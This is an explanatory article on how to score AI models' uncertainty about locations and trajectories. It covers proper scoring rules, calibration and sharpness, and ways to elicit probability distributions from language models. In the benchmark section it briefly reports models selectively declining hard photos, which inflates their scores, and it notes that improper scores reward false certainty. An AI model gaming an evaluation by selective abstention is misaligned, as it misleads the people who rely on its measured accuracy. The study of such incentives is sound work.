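# Scoring AI models' uncertainty about positions and coordinates

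## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain about a place?

Geolocation is the task of inferring where on Earth a photo or a piece of text comes from. Some photos reveal far more about their location than others. *Around the World in 80 Timesteps* (Dufour, Picard and colleagues, 2024) compares three cases. A picture of the Eiffel Tower fixes the photographer's position to within metres, a close-up of a kangaroo narrows it to Australia but not much further, and a featureless beach could be on almost any coast. Yet an AI model asked for the coordinates of all three photos will normally give one latitude and one longitude for each, so its answer for the beach looks just as exact as its answer for the tower.

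Most tests of these models ask for one pair of coordinates. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models give an address, a pair of coordinates and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for each image. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test in which eight models gave one latitude and longitude plus a city and country. Both tests mainly measure the distance between the model's point and the true one.

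Alternatively, we can ask the model for the probability of each place, given the photo. We can also ask for probabilities for the places that written descriptions refer to, the tracks of storms and the positions of objects in rooms.

### From a point to a distribution

A point estimate is a single best guess, such as one pair of coordinates. A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible answers. *PlaNet* (2016) describes an early system that produced such a distribution for where a photo was taken. The system divided the Earth's surface into cells and gave each one a probability of containing the photo's location. For one beach photo, it put the most probability on southern California, which was correct, and some on Mexico and the Mediterranean, where the beaches look similar. A системe's distribution can be reduced to a point estimate, for instance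 by choosing the most probable cell, but the distribution cannot be recovered from the point estimate.

Every photo comes from exactly one spot, so probabilities about its location describe the forecaster's information. They change when a road sign comes into view, and two forecasters with different information can reasonably give different probabilities. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, insist on this for weather forecasts, where people sometimes talk misleadingly of "the true probability" of rain. Scoring an AI model requires only a distribution obtained from it, whether or not the model has beliefs in any richer sense. Any procedure for obtaining that distribution is called elicitation.

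Smaller cells each hold less probability, and a single exact point holds none, so the useful quantity for continuous positions is density, the probability per unit of area. A model with no information about a location would spread its probability evenly over the Earth's surface, which is about 510 million square kilometres, giving a density of one 510-millionth per square kilometre. A model that spread all its probability evenly over one square, 100 metres on a side, would have a density of 100 per square kilometre there and zero elsewhere. A density can exceed one because it has to be multiplied by an area to give a probability.

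For a single number, such as latitude, quantiles are often more convenient. The 5% quantile is the value with 5% of the probability below it. Suppose a model's distribution for the latitude of a photo is a bell curve centred on 45°, with a standard deviation of 1°. Its 5% quantile is about 43.4° and its 95% quantile is about 46.6°, which gives a 90% interval from 43.4° to 46.6°. Positions on a map have no natural order, so this definition doesn't apply to them. We can still take quantiles of the latitude alone, or of the distance from some point. For the position itself, the counterpart of a 90% interval is a region that holds 90% of the probability.

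Such a region may well consist of several separate areas. When Dufour and colleagues gave their model a photo from inside an American football stadium, its distribution had a peak at each of several major cities with prominent teams. A distribution with separate areas of high probability like this is several-peaked. (The usual technical word is "multimodal", but in AI that also means "handling text and images".) *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows a forest track near Baie-Saint-Paul in Québec whose conifers would look just as typical of southern Scandinavia. The paper's model spread its probability over both regions, and one of the three guesses sampled from it was on the wrong continent. A set of sampled guesses that represents a whole distribution is called an ensemble.

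A distribution with several peaks is hard to summarize as one point. If a model thinks a forest track is in either Québec or southern Scandinavia, the halfway point between them is in the open Atlantic, south-east of Greenland, where the track cannot be.

The same problem arises indoors. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that hears "I left my backpack on the table" in a home with more than one table. Uncertainty about which table the speaker means produces separate peaks in the probability distribution, and uncertainty about where on that table the backpack lies sets the width of each peak. The system represents the two separately by giving each candidate table a weight and its own bell-shaped distribution.

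### Calibration and sharpness

One requirement for a good distribution over locations is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model draws 90% regions for a thousand photos, about 900 should contain the true location. The share that actually do is called the coverage.

People were checking this in weather forecasts long before AI models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained only half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster had said under 20%. The forecasts ranked the days in roughly the right order, but the high probabilities were far too high.

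Calibration isn't enough, though. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows why with a small simulation, in which each outcome is a randomly drawn number, representing the current state of the atmosphere, plus random noise. The "ideal" forecaster sees the state and is unsure only about the noise. The "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and issues the same long-run distribution every time. Over 10,000 rounds, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7%, but the ideal intervals were 3.29 units wide and the climatological ones 4.65.

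The difference is sharpness, which is how concentrated a distribution is, regardless of the true answer. In geolocation, the equivalent of the climatological forecaster would be a model that ignored the photo and always returned a map of where photos in general come from. Its regions would have the right coverage but would be useless for locating a particular photo.

Sharpness alone is even easier to get. A model that puts all its probability on one point is as sharp as possible, but it will usually be wrong. In Dufour and colleagues' model, a setting called the guidance scale strengthens the photo's influence on the prediction and so makes the distribution sharper. Turning it up made the model's best single guesses more accurate but made its distributions a worse match for the true spread of locations. The researchers therefore set it to 2 when they wanted a point and to 0 when they wanted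 a distribution. A model tuned to give good points doesn't necessarily give good probabilities.

Gneiting and colleagues put calibration before sharpness. They describe the aim as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", which means that predictions should be as precise as the evidence allows.

### Why a score must reward honesty

To compare two models one needs a number. A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and what actually happened and returns a grade. Gneiting and colleagues treat the grade as a penalty, so that lower is better. (In Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, it is a reward and higher is better, which can trip up anyone who reads both.)

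Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that a bad scoring formula changes what forecasters say. They start "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. His solution for yes-or-no questions is now called the Brier score. In its modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

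Suppose a forecaster is asked "Does this photo come from Chile?" and believes the probability of yes is 0.7. If the forecaster answers 0.7, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if the photo is from Chile and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't. The forecaster therefore expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The table compares this with the expected penalties for other answers. Its last column uses a rule that looks just as reasonable, the unsquared difference between probability and outcome.

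| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that scoring by the plain difference instead rewards claiming certainty. The best forecast is then always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the forecaster's belief, unless that belief is exactly one half.

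The algebra behind the Brier column is short. If the forecaster believes *q* and says *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. A rule that gave every forecast a penalty of 5 would be proper but useless, because an honest forecast would score the same as any other. Brier saw the main point in 1950, when he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952 and credit the term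 "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

Propriety matters for AI models as well as for people, who can game their scores, because developers use scoring formulas to train models and choose between them. If the formula favours false certainty, developers will tend to get falsely certain models, even if no one intended it. Proper scores also assess calibration and sharpness together, an advantage that Gneiting and colleagues stress. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for forecasts of a single number, is 0.56 for their ideal forecaster and 0.78 for their climatological one, whereas coverage could not distinguish the two.

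A raw score means little without a baseline. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his original formula, which adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so gives twice the modern value. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is the proportional improvement over this baseline, which is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 55%. However, Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson add that this problem goes away if the baseline comes from data other than the forecasts being tested.

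### Correct to within what distance?

Li and colleagues asked their models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, but the scale has no distance attached to it. A rating of 4 might mean "almost sure of the street" or "almost sure of the country". On street scenes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported higher confidence than OpenAI's o3, although the researchers judged the two comparable in accuracy, with median errors of 4.2 and 8.2 km. Higher ratings did go with better answers for some models, but the researchers conclude that confidence alone is not a reliable guide across models.

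A location estimate can be judged correct or incorrect only once someone has chosen how far from the true place it may be. Sometimes the application determines that distance. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) considers delivery platforms that ask drivers for a photo of the drop-off, and tests whether models can tell if a photo was taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. When the five models wrongly accepted a claim, their confidence was 0.8 or more in 83.8% of cases. Throwing out every acceptance below 0.8 would therefore have caught only about one false acceptance in six. The 83.8% figure doesn't measure calibration, because it leaves out how often the models were equally confident and right.

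When a model is asked "where is this?", any distance chosen as the cutoff for a correct answer is arbitrary. A predictive distribution implies a probability that the place lies within any given distance of the answer, so no cutoff has to be chosen.

### Three towns

Suppose towns A, B and C, each small enough to count as a point, stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 300 km. On a flat map, in kilometres, A is at (0, 0), B at (300, 0) and C at about (150, 260). A model receives a photo from one of the towns and assigns probabilities of 0.40 to A, 0.35 to B and 0.25 to C.

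Suppose the model answers "A". Given the same belief about the location, it should be 40% confident that it is correct if "correct" means within 25 km, and 100% confident if it means within 750 km.

If C were on another continent, the confidence in A at 25 km would still be 40%, though the situation would be very different for anyone who had to go and look. The Brier score wouldn't change either, because it treats the towns as labels and ignores the distances between them. In its original form it works for any number of categories, and it does reward honesty here. Wherever C is, the expected penalty is 0.655 for reporting 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and 1.20 for claiming to be certain of A. A score for positions also has to account for the distances between the towns, and the energy score, an extension of the CRPS, was designed to do this.

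## What do the usual location scores reward?

Geolocation benchmarks usually measure the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the Earth's surface, between the place a model names and the true one. To rank models, they combine hundreds or thousands of these distances into one figure, and how they combine them affects which guess a model should make.

### Distances, thresholds and game points

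Suppose a model's errors on five photos are 1, 5, 20, 300 and 9,000 km. Its mean error is about 1,865 km, nearly all of it from one photo, and its median error is 20 km. A few enormous errors hardly move the median, but the mean reflects their size. *Not Where You Think* (2026), a paper on protecting photos from geolocation, reports both the mean and the median. *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test on street-view panoramas, uses the median so that guesses on the wrong side of the planet don't dominate the score.

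Threshold accuracy is the share of guesses that land within a fixed distance of the truth. The usual thresholds are 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which roughly correspond to finding the right street, city, region, country and continent. On 5,000 street-level photos in *Where or Who?* (2026), a system called PLONK placed none of its guesses within 1 km, 6.6% within 25 km, 48.3% within 200 km and 88.5% within 2,500 km. The widest threshold is now of little use for assessing the best models, and *GeoBridge* (2026) describes it as coarse and often saturated.

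Another common score comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a Street View image is from. The formula is

score = 5000 · exp(−*d*/1492.7),

where *d* is the error in kilometres. The game's makers don't publish it, and the researchers behind *PIGEON* (2023) worked it out by recording results from play. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, an error of 200 km about 4,373, an error of 1,035 km half the maximum, and an error of 10,000 km only 6. Researchers often call this the GeoScore.

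Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mix these measures. GeoBench, an independent test whose results the research group Epoch AI republishes, awards up to 5,000 points per photo, falling exponentially with the guess's distance from the true location. *Pinpoint* (2026) reports the GeoScore, the mean error, threshold accuracy and how often the guess falls in the right city, region and country. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts coordinates as correct in its overall score if they are within 1 km. None of these figures depends on how sure the model was. Li and colleagues asked for a confidence rating but did not include it in any of their benchmark's listed metrics.

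The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives each model's median error and share of guesses within 1 km on 6,000 photos. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had nearly the same median error, at 384 and 385 km respectively, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photos within 1 km, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet 5.

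### The best guess depends on the score

A forecaster who has a whole distribution in mind but may give only one number has to choose which. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how much this choice matters with a simulated, highly volatile asset price. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true mean every day. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

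The statistician's error came from the choice of estimate, because absolute error rewards reporting the median of the distribution, which here was less than half the mean. A third forecaster with the same knowledge reported the median and got the error down to 0.86.

For a single number, squared error rewards reporting the mean of the forecaster's distribution, and absolute error rewards reporting the median. Counting a forecast as correct when it is within a distance *c* of the truth rewards the midpoint of whichever interval of length 2*c* holds the most probability. On a map, scoring by distance rewards the point with the lowest expected distance from the truth, which is also a kind of median. Gneiting concludes that one should either tell forecasters the scoring formula in advance or ask for a specific feature of their distribution, such as the mean. He does not consider it meaningful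 to ask for "a forecast" and then pick a formula.

The three towns show how far apart the best guesses can be. Each town is 300 km from the other two, and the model gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25. Suppose a benchmark contains many photos for which the model gives these probabilities, and that the probabilities are well calibrated. The table shows the results of making the same guess for every such photo.

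| Guess | Mean error | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | GeoGuessr-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 180 km | 300 km | 40% | 40% | 4,454 |
| Halfway from A to B | 177 km | 150 km | 0% | 75% | 4,442 |
| Centre of the triangle | 173 km | 173 km | 0% | 100% | 4,452 |
| The point (122, 50) | 170 km | 185 km | 0% | 75% | 4,462 |

The centre is 173 km from every town, so the photo cannot have come from there. Yet guessing the centre still has a lower mean error than A. It scores zero at the 25 km threshold and full marks at 200 km, and papers routinely report both scores side by side.

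The guess with the lowest mean error is the point (122, 50), in open country about 130 km from A. Town A would be the best guess for mean error only if its probability rose to about 0.47 and the other two shrank in proportion. The median error is lowest halfway between two towns, because a guess there is within 150 km of the truth more than half the time, and how far off it is the rest of the time doesn't affect the median.

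The GeoGuessr-style score hardly distinguishes A from the centre in this triangle, but it would in a much larger one. If the towns were 3,000 km apart (and the map still flat), guessing A would earn about 2,402 points and guessing the centre about 1,567, even though the centre would still have the lower mean error (1,732 km against 1,800 km). When the candidates are close together, the score falls roughly in proportion to distance. When they are thousands of kilometres apart, it works more like a threshold, because a guess that is already very wrong loses few extra points by being even further off.

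Real systems show a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues list results on a large street-level test set for an older regression model, which outputs coordinates directly, and a classifier called ISNs, which picks a cell on a grid. The regression model had a lower mean error (1,481 km against 2,308 km) but a worse GeoScore (3,028 against 3,331), and it got the right city less often (0.7% of the time against 4.2%). We would expect this if the regression model tended to answer with a point between the candidates, but the two systems differ in other ways, so the figures alone can't prove it.

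Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*, gave language models the written descriptions of 43 land grants and scored their coordinates by mean and median error. In the logs, models found several candidate places and sometimes averaged their coordinates. Averaging is sensible when the score is based on mean error, but the final answer then no longer shows how far apart the candidates were. Mioduski suggests that this spread could help predict how wrong the answer is.

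### Scoring only the closest of several guesses

A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so benchmarks for predicting the movements of vehicles and pedestrians let a model submit several trajectories (K, typically six). The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over the whole trajectory, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the final time step. The usual scores, minADE and minFDE, take the error of the closest trajectory and ignore the others.

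Such a "best-of-K" score gives a model credit for covering more than one possibility, but it doesn't reward honest probabilities. With three guesses in the three-town example, a model can name A, B and C and always get a perfect score. It would get the same score if it assigned A a 98% probability.

Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, analyse what happens when a model draws its K guesses at random from the distribution it reports. They take a case with only two outcomes. Suppose a car will turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the model reports a probability *p* for left. The chance that all K guesses are wrong is

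0.8(1 − *p*)^K + 0.2*p*^K.

With one guess, the best-scoring report is *p* = 1, which is false certainty. With two guesses, it is 0.8, the true probability. With six, it is about 0.57, and reporting that instead of 0.8 cuts the chance that every guess misses from 5.2% to 1.2%. As K grows, the best-scoring report approaches 0.5, whatever the true probability. Averaging the error over all K guesses doesn't solve the problem, because the model then scores best by making the same guess every time.

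A model that can choose its guesses deliberately sometimes scores better by clustering them than by scattering them. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) points out that minFDE can reward several guesses close together in the most likely area, since one of them may then land very near the truth. The miss rate counts the cases in which no guess falls inside a window around the true endpoint, such as a circle with a radius of 2 metres. It rewards spreading the guesses out, because a second guess in the same window adds nothing.

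Knoche and colleagues demonstrated the conflict by selecting six trajectories from one trained model in two ways, without changing its predictive distribution. Choosing trajectories to cover many windows gave a miss rate of 9.0% and a minFDE of 1.33 metres, while choosing them to minimise distance error gave 12.0% and 1.03 metres. Knoche and colleagues therefore recommend training models to produce a good distribution and choosing the guesses for each benchmark afterwards, which is close to Gneiting's advice.

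Some benchmarks also require a probability for each trajectory. *Recover to Predict* (2026) adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)² to minFDE, where *p* is the probability the model gave the closest trajectory. This penalty resembles the Brier score but leaves out the probabilities of the other trajectories. The omission makes no difference with two options, since one probability fixes the other, but it does with three. A model that names all three towns, and whose own probabilities for them are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, would get a slightly better expected score by reporting about 0.47, 0.39 and 0.15.

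Shahroudi and colleagues propose replacing best-of-K scores with the energy score, which takes every guess into account. Some researchers report both kinds of score. For example, *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of flying obstacles, gives best-of-five errors alongside the CRPS and the log score.

### What does a model lose by hiding its doubt?

A model limited to one pair of coordinates can still express doubt by refusing to answer. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents look around and move through Street View before giving coordinates. The instructions allow "I do not know", but that answer earns 0 points and any guess earns more, so "declining to guess is never optimal". In Wei and colleagues' results, even guesses spread uniformly over the globe average 131 points.

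Some models declined to answer anyway, which lowered their scores. On the 80 locations that the researchers picked themselves, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 answered only about 29% and 35% of the time. When they did answer, they averaged 4,324 and 4,419 points, more than the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered every time. This doesn't show that they were better at geolocation, because they may have answered only for the easier locations. With refusals counted as zeros, their averages fell to 1,243 and 1,547.

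Leaving refusals out of the average creates the opposite incentive, since a model can improve its score by declining hard photos. Li and colleagues count failures to give a usable answer separately, as an "identification rate". According to *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), Llama-3.2-90B responded in only about 46% of cases on their benchmark and often declined when it was uncertain, which made its results look better than they were.

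A model that does answer is not penalized for leaving out its uncertainty. If one model gives town A a probability of 0.40 and another gives it 0.98, both should answer "A" under a 25 km threshold, so their marks will be identical whether or not A is correct. Varying the answer to show uncertainty would only make the score worse. A model that named each town with the probability it assigned to that town would have a mean error of 196.5 km, compared with 180 km for always answering "A".

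Gneiting's theory explains why. If a benchmark took a model's whole distribution, found the point with the best expected score under that distribution and graded only that point, the result would be a proper scoring rule, so misreporting its distribution could not improve the model's expected score. But the rule would not be strictly proper, because every distribution with the same best point would get the same grade.

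## How can a model be asked for a distribution instead of a point?

Some systems, such as PlaNet, are built to output a predictive distribution directly. Language models output text, so we must either ask a question whose answer describes a distribution or look at the numbers the model computes to produce the text. Seven methods are available, and they can give quite different distributions for the same model and photo.

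### A centre and a radius

The simplest request is for a latitude, a longitude and the radius of a circle that contains the true place with 90% probability. Natural history museums have long described places in almost this way, because many of their specimens have labels such as "4 km E of Bariloche" and no coordinates. *The point-radius method for georeferencing locality descriptions and calculating associated uncertainty* (Wieczorek, Guo and Hijmans, 2004) gives rules for turning each label into a point and a radius. The collector may have measured from anywhere in Bariloche, so the size of the town adds to the radius. The radius also allows for the vagueness of "4 km" and "E", the scale of the map, the precision of the coordinates and any doubt about which coordinate system the source used.

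The museums' radius, however, is a maximum with no probability attached. *Georeferencing Best Practices* (Chapman and Wieczorek, 2020) defines it as the distance to the furthest point where the true location might be. A model asked for its "uncertainty in kilometres" could reasonably give either this maximum or its typical error, so the question has to specify the 90%. Language models can now do part of the museums' work, but without the radius. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to turn each specimen description into a single point. It placed 65% of records within 10 km on average across the datasets.

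A 90% radius is only one fact about a distribution, and we have to assume the rest. If the distribution is a round bell curve with a standard deviation of σ in every direction, the probability that the place lies within a distance *r* of the centre is

1 − exp(−*r*²/2σ²).

If the model's uncertainty follows a circular bell curve with standard deviation σ in each direction, the probability that the place lies within distance *r* of the model's best guess reaches 90% when *r* is 2.15σ. A stated 90% radius of 100 km therefore means that σ is about 47 km and the 50% radius is about 55 km. One more question, asking the model for its 50% radius, can check whether the bell curve fits. If the model gives 20 km instead of 55, its distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve.

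A circle has only one centre, so it represents the possibilities poorly when a photo could come from several places. In the three-town example, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, any two towns have a combined probability of at most 75%, so a 90% circle must include all three. The smallest such circle has a radius of 173 km and covers about 94,000 square kilometres, nearly all of it countryside where the photo can't have been taken. A bell curve fitted to this circle would be highest at the centre, where there is no town.

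Museum researchers ran into a similar problem. Wieczorek and colleagues advise against giving any coordinates for "San Jose, Mexico", because the label fits several places. *Large Multi-modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing* (2025) describes later refinements, which replace the circle with a density that follows the shape of the named feature.

A radius with a stated probability is much clearer than a bare confidence rating. In *Not Where You Think*, the model rates its confidence from 0 to 1, but the prompt defines the ratings by geographic detail. A rating of 0.70 to 0.89 means the right city and probably the right neighbourhood, while 0.20 to 0.44 means only the country or a larger region. So a model that was 99% sure of the country but could not narrow down the region would have to report less than 0.45.

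### Quantiles of latitude and longitude

We can also ask for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, for example, of the latitude and of the longitude. Joining the quantiles gives a cumulative curve for each coordinate, although we still need an assumption about the tails beyond the outermost quantiles. Unlike a circle, these curves can describe uncertainty that is lopsided or wider from north to south than from east to west.

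The two sets of quantiles don't record which latitudes go with which longitudes. Suppose a model describes the three towns perfectly in this way. If we then combine the two curves as though they were independent, we get these probabilities:

| | 0 km east | 150 km east | 300 km east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 km north | 0.10 | 0.06 (town C) | 0.09 |
| 0 km north | 0.30 (town A) | 0.19 | 0.26 (town B) |

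Town C's probability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.06, and about 38% of the total is now in three spots with no town. Both lists are correct, so better calibration of the separate quantiles would not help.

A 90% interval for latitude and a 90% interval for longitude form a box, but the box may hold as little as 80% of the probability, because the place can be outside either interval. If we ask for 95% intervals instead, the box will hold at least 90%, provided the intervals themselves are right. To learn how longitude depends on latitude, we could ask follow-up questions such as "If the latitude is 47°, what are the quantiles of the longitude?", but this would take many more questions.

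### A weighted list of candidates

A more natural request is for a list of places the photo could have come from, with a probability and a radius for each. For the Québec forest track described earlier, a model might give 60% to Québec, 35% to southern Scandinavia and 5% to "somewhere else". If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are bell curves with the stated centres and radii, the density at a point *x* is

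*w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₀*b*(*x*).

The last term spreads the leftover probability *w*₀ over a broad background *b*, such as a map of where photos in general come from. Naveen and colleagues combine their candidate tables in the same way.

Listing alternatives can also improve the probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which models assigned several candidate answers probabilities that had to sum to one. This lowered the Brier score on several question-answering datasets, especially for smaller models, but raised it for one model on a set of olympiad problems.

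The main weakness is that a model may include an unlikely candidate in one reply and leave it out of the next. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models for the probabilities that a described traveller would fly to each of 300 US airports. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, one reply from Llama-3.3-70B gave non-zero probabilities to 19 airports, while 20 replies combined gave them to 32. With the much smaller 8B model, the number rose from 29 to 100. The most probable destinations stabilised after a few replies. An airport's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that the model treats it as impossible, and averaging several lists is safer than relying on one.

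Asking a model for a probability for every possibility doesn't necessarily produce a reliable distribution. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) compares this approach with asking for only the top candidates and the total probability left for the rest, using questions about an opponent's pieces in a game. The full list was brittle when the researchers asked for it repeatedly at the same point in the game. In one version, the answers depended on the order in which the prompt listed the pieces, even though that order was irrelevant to the question.

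### Asking the same question many times

We can ask a model for coordinates in a hundred separate conversations and treat the answers as an ensemble. The model never has to describe its uncertainty, and the answers can form any number of clusters. Detecting rare possibilities takes many repeats, though. If the model gives a place 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in a hundred answers.

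The spread of the answers depends on a setting called temperature. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Before drawing one, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. As *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains, low temperatures concentrate the probability on one or a few tokens and high temperatures even it out. If the choice between the three towns came down to a single token, the answers would divide like this:

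| Temperature | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 37% | 34% | 29% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, so it is the natural choice for sampling a distribution. Even then, a model's answers may agree closely and still be wrong. Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, asked two models 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers had a north-south standard deviation of only about 18 metres, but their average was 316 metres too far north, about 17 standard deviations from the true position. GPT-4o's answers were more scattered, with a north-south standard deviation of about 153 metres, and their average was 214 metres too far north. An ellipse drawn to hold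 95% of a model's answers would have included the monument for GPT-4o but missed it by a wide margin for Gemini.

This example shows that the scatter of the answers measures how repeatable they are rather than how wrong they might be. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that better-known landmarks to the north biased the estimates towards them, and such an error affects every repeat. One monument can't show which model is better calibrated in general.

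Another problem is that a model asked repeatedly for its best guess should give the same one every time, so the answers would have no spread. We could ask for a random draw from the model's distribution instead, but models are bad at this even when the prompt spells out the distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose with equal probability among left, right, up, down and fire. They favoured "up", but when the list was in a different order, they favoured "left" and "right". Larger and more advanced models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, also failed to sample reliably.

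*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) distinguishes knowing a distribution from being able to sample from it. Llama-3.1-70B was good at judging whether a series of coin flips fitted a stated probability of heads, but it could not produce flips that fitted one. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes having the model write 30 draws in a single reply, a shortcut that probably has the same weakness.

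### Reading the digits as a tree

If we have access to a model's token probabilities, we can compute its distribution over numbers without sampling. A model that writes numbers one digit at a time computes a probability for each possible first digit, then for each second digit given the first, and so on. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, use these probabilities to train models on numbers with a fixed count of digits. At each position, they keep only the probabilities of the ten digits and rescale them to sum to one. They then multiply the probabilities of a number's digits to get the probability of that number.

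Suppose we ask for the latitude of the forest track in whole degrees north, as two digits. The model might give these (invented) probabilities:

| First digit | Second digit | Latitude | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.6) | 6 (0.3) | 46° | 0.18 |
| 4 (0.6) | 7 (0.5) | 47° | 0.30 |
| 4 (0.6) | 8 (0.2) | 48° | 0.12 |
| 5 (0.4) | 6 (0.3) | 56° | 0.12 |
| 5 (0.4) | 7 (0.3) | 57° | 0.12 |
| 5 (0.4) | 8 (0.4) | 58° | 0.16 |

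The distribution has one peak at the latitude of Québec and another at that of southern Scandinavia. To find the probability that the latitude is 56° or less, we add the probability that the first digit is below 5 (0.6) to the probability that it is 5 and the second digit is 6 or less (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12), which gives 0.72. We don't need the probabilities of the second digits after 4, because they sum to one. A four-digit number has 10,000 possible values, but we need only four sets of digit probabilities to find the probability below any threshold.

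The model writes the longitude next, with probabilities that depend on the latitude it has already written. After "47", it might put 90% of its probability on longitudes near 70° west, and after "58", it might put 90% on longitudes near 14° east. The probability of 47° north and a longitude near 70° west is then 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Following each latitude's branch separately preserves which longitudes go with which latitudes, information that is lost when latitude and longitude have separate quantiles.

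Biggs and Willis (2026) note in *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* that when a model predicts several values one after another, its predictions depend on the order. A language model may therefore give a different joint distribution if it writes the longitude before the latitude, although a consistent forecaster would give the same one.

Models may also make poor use of the latitude. *GPSBench* (2026) includes questions such as "Given latitude 10.33384° and the location name San Diego, what is the longitude?" San Diego, California, is at about 33° north, so the latitude rules it out. Models answered such questions correctly 8.3% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 12.4%. These questions test exact knowledge of places, so a model could fail them and still have sensible broad probabilities. But the results suggest that the second half of the tree deserves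 less trust than the first.

Latitudes of 49.9° and 50.1° are close together but start with different digits, so a model that writes one digit at a time has to split its probability between them at the first digit. Choosing the most likely digit at each step can also miss the most likely number. For example, a model might give "4" a probability of 0.6 as the first digit, spread evenly over the ten possible second digits, and "5" a probability of 0.4, all of it on 58°. It would then write a latitude in the forties, even though each of those has a probability of 0.06 and 58° has a probability of 0.4.

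There are practical obstacles too. Some models treat several digits as one token, and some providers reveal only the few most probable tokens. If a model reasons before answering and has just written that the photo must be from Québec, the probabilities of the digits that follow will show little doubt, so we would have to average over many separate runs of reasoning.

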